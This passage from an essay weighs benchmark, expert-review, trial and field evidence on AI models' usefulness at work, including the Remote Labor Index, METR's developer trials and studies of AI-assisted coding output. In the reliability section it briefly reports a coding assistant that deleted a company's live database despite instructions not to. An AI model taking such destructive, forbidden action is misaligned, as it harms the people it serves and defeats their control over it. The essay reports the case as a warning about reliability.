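Some of the score depends on presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and look at the pages it produced raised its score by five points. A better prompt, like a better harness, can therefore be mistaken for a better model.

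Unlike most exam scores, these results can be turned into a rough estimate of time saved. Suppose a professional needs seven hours for a task and one hour to check a model's version, and does the whole job again if the version isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average time is:

hours = 1 + 7 × (1 − *p*)

This comes to just over seven hours at GPT-4o's 13.7%, so trying the model first saves no time. It falls to 4.7 hours at 47.6% and 2.8 hours at 74%. A model can therefore go from useless to quite useful while still losing most comparisons with an expert. The calculation is generous because it counts every win or tie as usable work and assumes that the check catches every serious mistake.

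GDPval also uses tasks that someone has already specified exactly. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models the full context in a single request and found that performance fell when they supplied less of it. They left out work that depends on talking to people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. Professionals can spend much of their week finding out what a client wants, and GDPval provides little evidence of whether models have become better at that.

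### Freelance projects

In October 2025, the best models were close to matching experts on GDPval, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, was 2.5%. The index comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its 240 projects, which came from freelancers on Upwork and include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing up a floor plan. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, and half took more than 11.5 hours.

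Three evaluators compare each piece of work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost everything fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

The difference from GDPval arises partly because many freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound, and a single corrupt file or missing scene can ruin an otherwise acceptable project. Estimates of how close models are to replacing professionals depend heavily on which professionals a test covers.

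Successive models from the same developer have nonetheless improved at almost every step:

| Model | Accepted projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 or 6, depending on settings | 2.1% to 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

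The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which match whole numbers out of 240. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026, but the index's makers now list 15.8%. Differences of one or two projects are not meaningful, but the gap between Fable 5's 38 and Opus 4.8's 20 is harder to attribute to chance.

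It is hard to say how fast this rise is. The score grew sixfold in about nine months, from 2.5% to 15.8%, but only by 13 percentage points. On the S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is as big a step as going from 27% to 73%, because scores near the bottom change slowly.

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. At launch, each model had a budget of $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models in the table, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, had $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. They also had stronger software, over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second copy of the model criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out.

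Nobody has published results for an older model under the new conditions, so it's impossible to tell how much of the increase from 4.2% to 15.8% is due to the models. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 has fewer confounding differences, though the budget was larger.

The Center for AI Safety displays three pieces of Fable 5's work (the ring, the advertisement and the floor plan) and says that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

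It also tried to calculate time horizons but gave up, because models' success rates did not fall as projects got longer. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's doubling times describe software tasks, where longer tasks are usually harder, so they can't be applied to freelance work like this just by changing the number of hours.

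### An automated judge that flatters newer models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge. This was an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The Center tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on four older models or agents, which had an average acceptance rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

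| Models | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models or agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Acceptance by human evaluators rose five points from the older group to Opus 4.8. The automated judge would have shown a rise of almost 16 points. About two-thirds of that apparent progress would have been growing error, because the judge became more lenient as the work looked more professional.

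GPT-5.5's bathroom design is an example of this. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but AI agents, including the one acting as judge, are still bad at using that kind of software.

A judge tuned to agree with people about one set of models will usually be less accurate on any new set. This less worrying explanation would account for part of the error, but it doesn't obviously explain two large errors in the same direction.

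The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it would have been a decent substitute for people in deciding which model is better. But it would have been badly wrong about how much better, which should make us more cautious about other tests that use a language model to grade long, open-ended work.

### Research without an answer key

Expert judgement matters even more when nobody can specify a good answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The answers weren't online, so the agents could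 not have memorised them.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both scores are clear rejections.

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one software bug. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

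The agents lacked judgement about the research. Both started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both agents used less than half of their model-use budget. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims and kept the same experiments.

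Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on the five research problems in METR's suite, but those problems give the agent a score to improve. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had to decide what evidence would settle the question, and high scores on problems like METR's were a poor predictor of whether they could do so.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the same questions. Either fact could have made them harsher. But the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in around 15 rounds of revision. The experiment didn't include a good paper, so we can't tell whether they would have rejected that too. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

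Two questions are too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed. Top conferences also reject most of the papers people submit, so a rejection doesn't show that an agent is worse than the average researcher, although scores this low come closer to showing it. The results also can't show progress, because no earlier generation of models has attempted the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers.

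## Trials and field records of people using the models

Expert reviewers can judge a model's work when it does the whole job, but most people choose which parts to give the model, then check and fix the results. Whether this helps depends on how well they would have done alone, so researchers have to compare people who use a model with people who don't.

### Slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Its 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer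 could use AI on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

The developers described each job before the coin toss, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting jobs into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while outside experts expected cuts of 39% (economics) and 38% (machine learning). The jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% allows for that. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, so users' impressions of any new model, good or bad, may be unreliable.

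Screen recordings and interviews suggest some causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, though the researchers warn that such comparisons rest on small samples.

The result is compatible with high benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, whereas these jobs took people who already knew the code two hours on average. Even if a model is good at programming, an expert can take longer to supervise it than to do the work alone. But a prediction of these developers' time savings based on coding scores would have been badly wrong.

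### The second round

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 others. They submitted over 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random which ones they could do with AI. This time, AI seemed to save time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
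| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

An invented example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. The developer excludes from the study three of the five tasks that AI speeds up. AI speeds up only two of the remaining seven, so the measured saving is 14%.

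METR also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to accept the tedious tasks. Some ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the real benefit.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a time saving of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. Its author chose inputs to favour a large saving, so the 20% shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

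### Two rounds and a trend

Jobs took the 16 original developers 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. For the ten who returned, the later ratio was 0.82, which is 31% lower. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that fall is roughly 5% to 50%. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the second figure covers only some of the original developers.

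Developers' choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the improvement either. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial says he was already holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. If developers did this equally in both rounds, the resulting error mostly cancels out when the rounds are compared. METR thinks they did it more in the second round, which would make the real improvement larger than the measured one.

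The two rounds are therefore reasonable evidence that AI became more useful to these developers, but they can't show whether it did so steadily. They can't show how much of the change came from better models either, because the developers had also gained a year's practice and moved to new software, such as Claude Code, that lets a model work on its own for longer.

A third round would be harder still if even fewer developers agree to work without AI. METR (2026) has also turned to surveys, which are cheap, but it describes them as flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. In the first trial, the developers misestimated their own time saving by 39 percentage points.

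### Novices in a laboratory

The developers METR studied were experts who needed little help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with people who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

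The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped or hindered them.

The trial is also weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the lower rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

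In a later, unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a moderate handicap to a large benefit. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group with more people at an early step will tend to have more at the later ones too.

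Tests of biological knowledge had suggested a much larger benefit. Frontier models were already outperforming experts on several of them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on such tests, taken on a computer, from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. At that ratio, about 17 people with models would have completed the core sequence in the laboratory, instead of the four who did. The ratio is also higher than the top of the trial's interval for that sequence, which was 2.62.

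The two studies used different people and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. But some of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering a question and doing the work. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. A novice may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer from a model that an expert could recognise as wrong.

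Participants used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The trial qualifies what high biology scores meant for beginners at that time. It can't show whether the benefit is growing, because nobody gave an earlier or later generation of models to a similar group.

### Twice as many changes to the code

Companies' records cover more people over a longer time than a trial can, but the people in them aren't randomly assigned to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer got merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting it.

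The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Many things besides AI could have contributed to that rise, including the target itself. He and colleagues therefore compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use didn't change. This lowers the estimate to 1.46 times. Developers wrote about 12% more pull requests as soon as they adopted AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more.

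The size of the effect depends a lot on the method. A simpler comparison gives an average gain from adoption of 42%. Two methods that compare each developer only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also describe their results as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, because the company was keen on AI, set no limit on spending and had a lot of new code.

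AI seems to help more on newer projects. Adopting it raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on old, complex projects that they knew well.

The number of pull requests depends on people and company rules as well as on the models. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, though longer code isn't necessarily more useful.

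The company also checked its code less carefully. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. METR's maintainers would have refused about two in five of the changes that passed automated tests, so the company may be merging work that a careful reviewer would have sent back. The share of changes it had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss faults that take months to appear.

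### More code than software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compare people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people one year earlier. They look at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return a result.

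This table shows the increase in each kind of output about five to seven months after adoption:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | n/a | 30% |

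The paper's main finding is that AI raises commits by 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. The 180% should be treated with caution because it is the sum of three effects measured on different groups, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The figure is also an average of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 60. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to only about 90%.

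Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from commits to releases to bottlenecks. Suppose a release takes ten hours, five for writing code and five for reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls to 5.5 hours and output rises by 82%. If the next model doubles that writing speed, the total falls to 5.25 hours and output rises by less than 5%. The second model might be much better than the first, but a count of releases would barely show it.

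They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

Demand for the software has risen even less. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces studied, which include Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. The new apps could be poor, or people may not have found them. People also want to spend only so much time on apps. Downloads might stay flat even if models became perfect programmers, so downloads are very weak evidence about capability.

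Commits reflect what the model does more directly than releases, which are closer to what customers want. But commits can also rise because a model is wordy or because developers save their work more often. None of these counts can replace a test of capability, but the smaller rise in releases does undermine the idea that a large gain in coding brings an equally large gain in finished software.

### Better models or more practice

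If models are becoming more useful with each generation, people in the same workplace should get more done when a better model arrives. In a study at their company, He and colleagues looked for this effect after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the models from other causes. Developers were using AI more every month, so output rose after any date they picked. When the researchers tested an invented release date in August 2025, before any of the three models came out, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The test isn't a perfect control, because two other models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, came out that month. The company's records also don't show which model each developer used.

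Demirer and colleagues had more success, though they studied developers across GitHub rather than in one workplace. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The boost to their commits leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the latest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change in the months after they adopted it, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, drove most of the later gain.

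This is the best field evidence here that a new generation made a difference, but it depends heavily on a single date. The group's record ends a few weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared. The comparison group comes from a year earlier, so anything else that led programmers to do more in late 2025, including improvements to Claude Code, would look like an effect of the model. It would be useful to repeat the analysis with a false release date, the check that raised doubts about He and colleagues' result.

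### Capability without reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI's effects depend on reliability and adoption rather than on test scores. A model that usually succeeds may still have little use if nobody can tell when it will fail. Even a reliable model changes little until people reorganise their work around it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 15 models on two benchmarks with 12 measures of reliability. These cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes in its instructions or tools, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids causing serious harm when it does. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose noticeably but overall reliability improved only a little.

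What this means for users depends on how the paper defines reliability. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that were independent of accuracy. For consistency of results, they run each task several times, find the success rate *p*, and average this over all the tasks:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 0 for a task on which the model succeeds half the time, and 1 for a task on which it always succeeds or always fails. A model whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% therefore has a consistency of 0.36 both before and after. Robustness scores divide accuracy under difficult conditions by accuracy under normal ones, so they also stay the same if both accuracies double.

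So users may have benefited from more accurate models even though reliability is flat, but higher accuracy hasn't brought the predictability they need before they can stop checking the output. This seriously limits the models' use in jobs where a single mistake can do a lot of damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. In an average success rate, that would count as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

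### Slow organisations

Others reply that organisations change slowly, so small effects don't show that models have small capabilities. Some researchers who make this argument point to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked and trained their staff. In the researchers' own study, developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months of using AI and about twice after nine.

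Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this reply, since slow adoption is half of their own argument. Weak effects are poor evidence of weak models, as the reply says. But output could keep rising for years as companies learn to use the models they already have, so growing effects are also poor evidence of improving models. Without some further prediction, an explanation that blames slow organisations when output is flat and credits the models when it rises would fit almost any result.

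An experiment could supply one. A company would randomly give some developers the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with the same software around both, and count the work that passes careful human review. It would also keep one group on the older model for a year to see how much people gain from practice and reorganisation alone. The explanations lead to different predictions:

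| What mostly limits the benefit | Newer model compared with older, in the same month | Older model after a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| The capability that tests measure | Clearly more finished work | Little change |
| Reliability | More finished work only if the newer model is also more reliable | Little change |
| Slow organisations | Little difference | Clearly more finished work |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the experiment would show roughly how much each contributes. Repeating it with three or four generations of models would come closer than any existing study to showing whether they are becoming steadily more useful at work.

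He and colleagues recommend something similar, in which different teams or companies get a new tool at different times. A company could do this fairly cheaply by making a random half of its developers wait a few months for the next model. Given METR's experience, it should expect some of them to refuse, or to save their hardest tasks until the wait is over.
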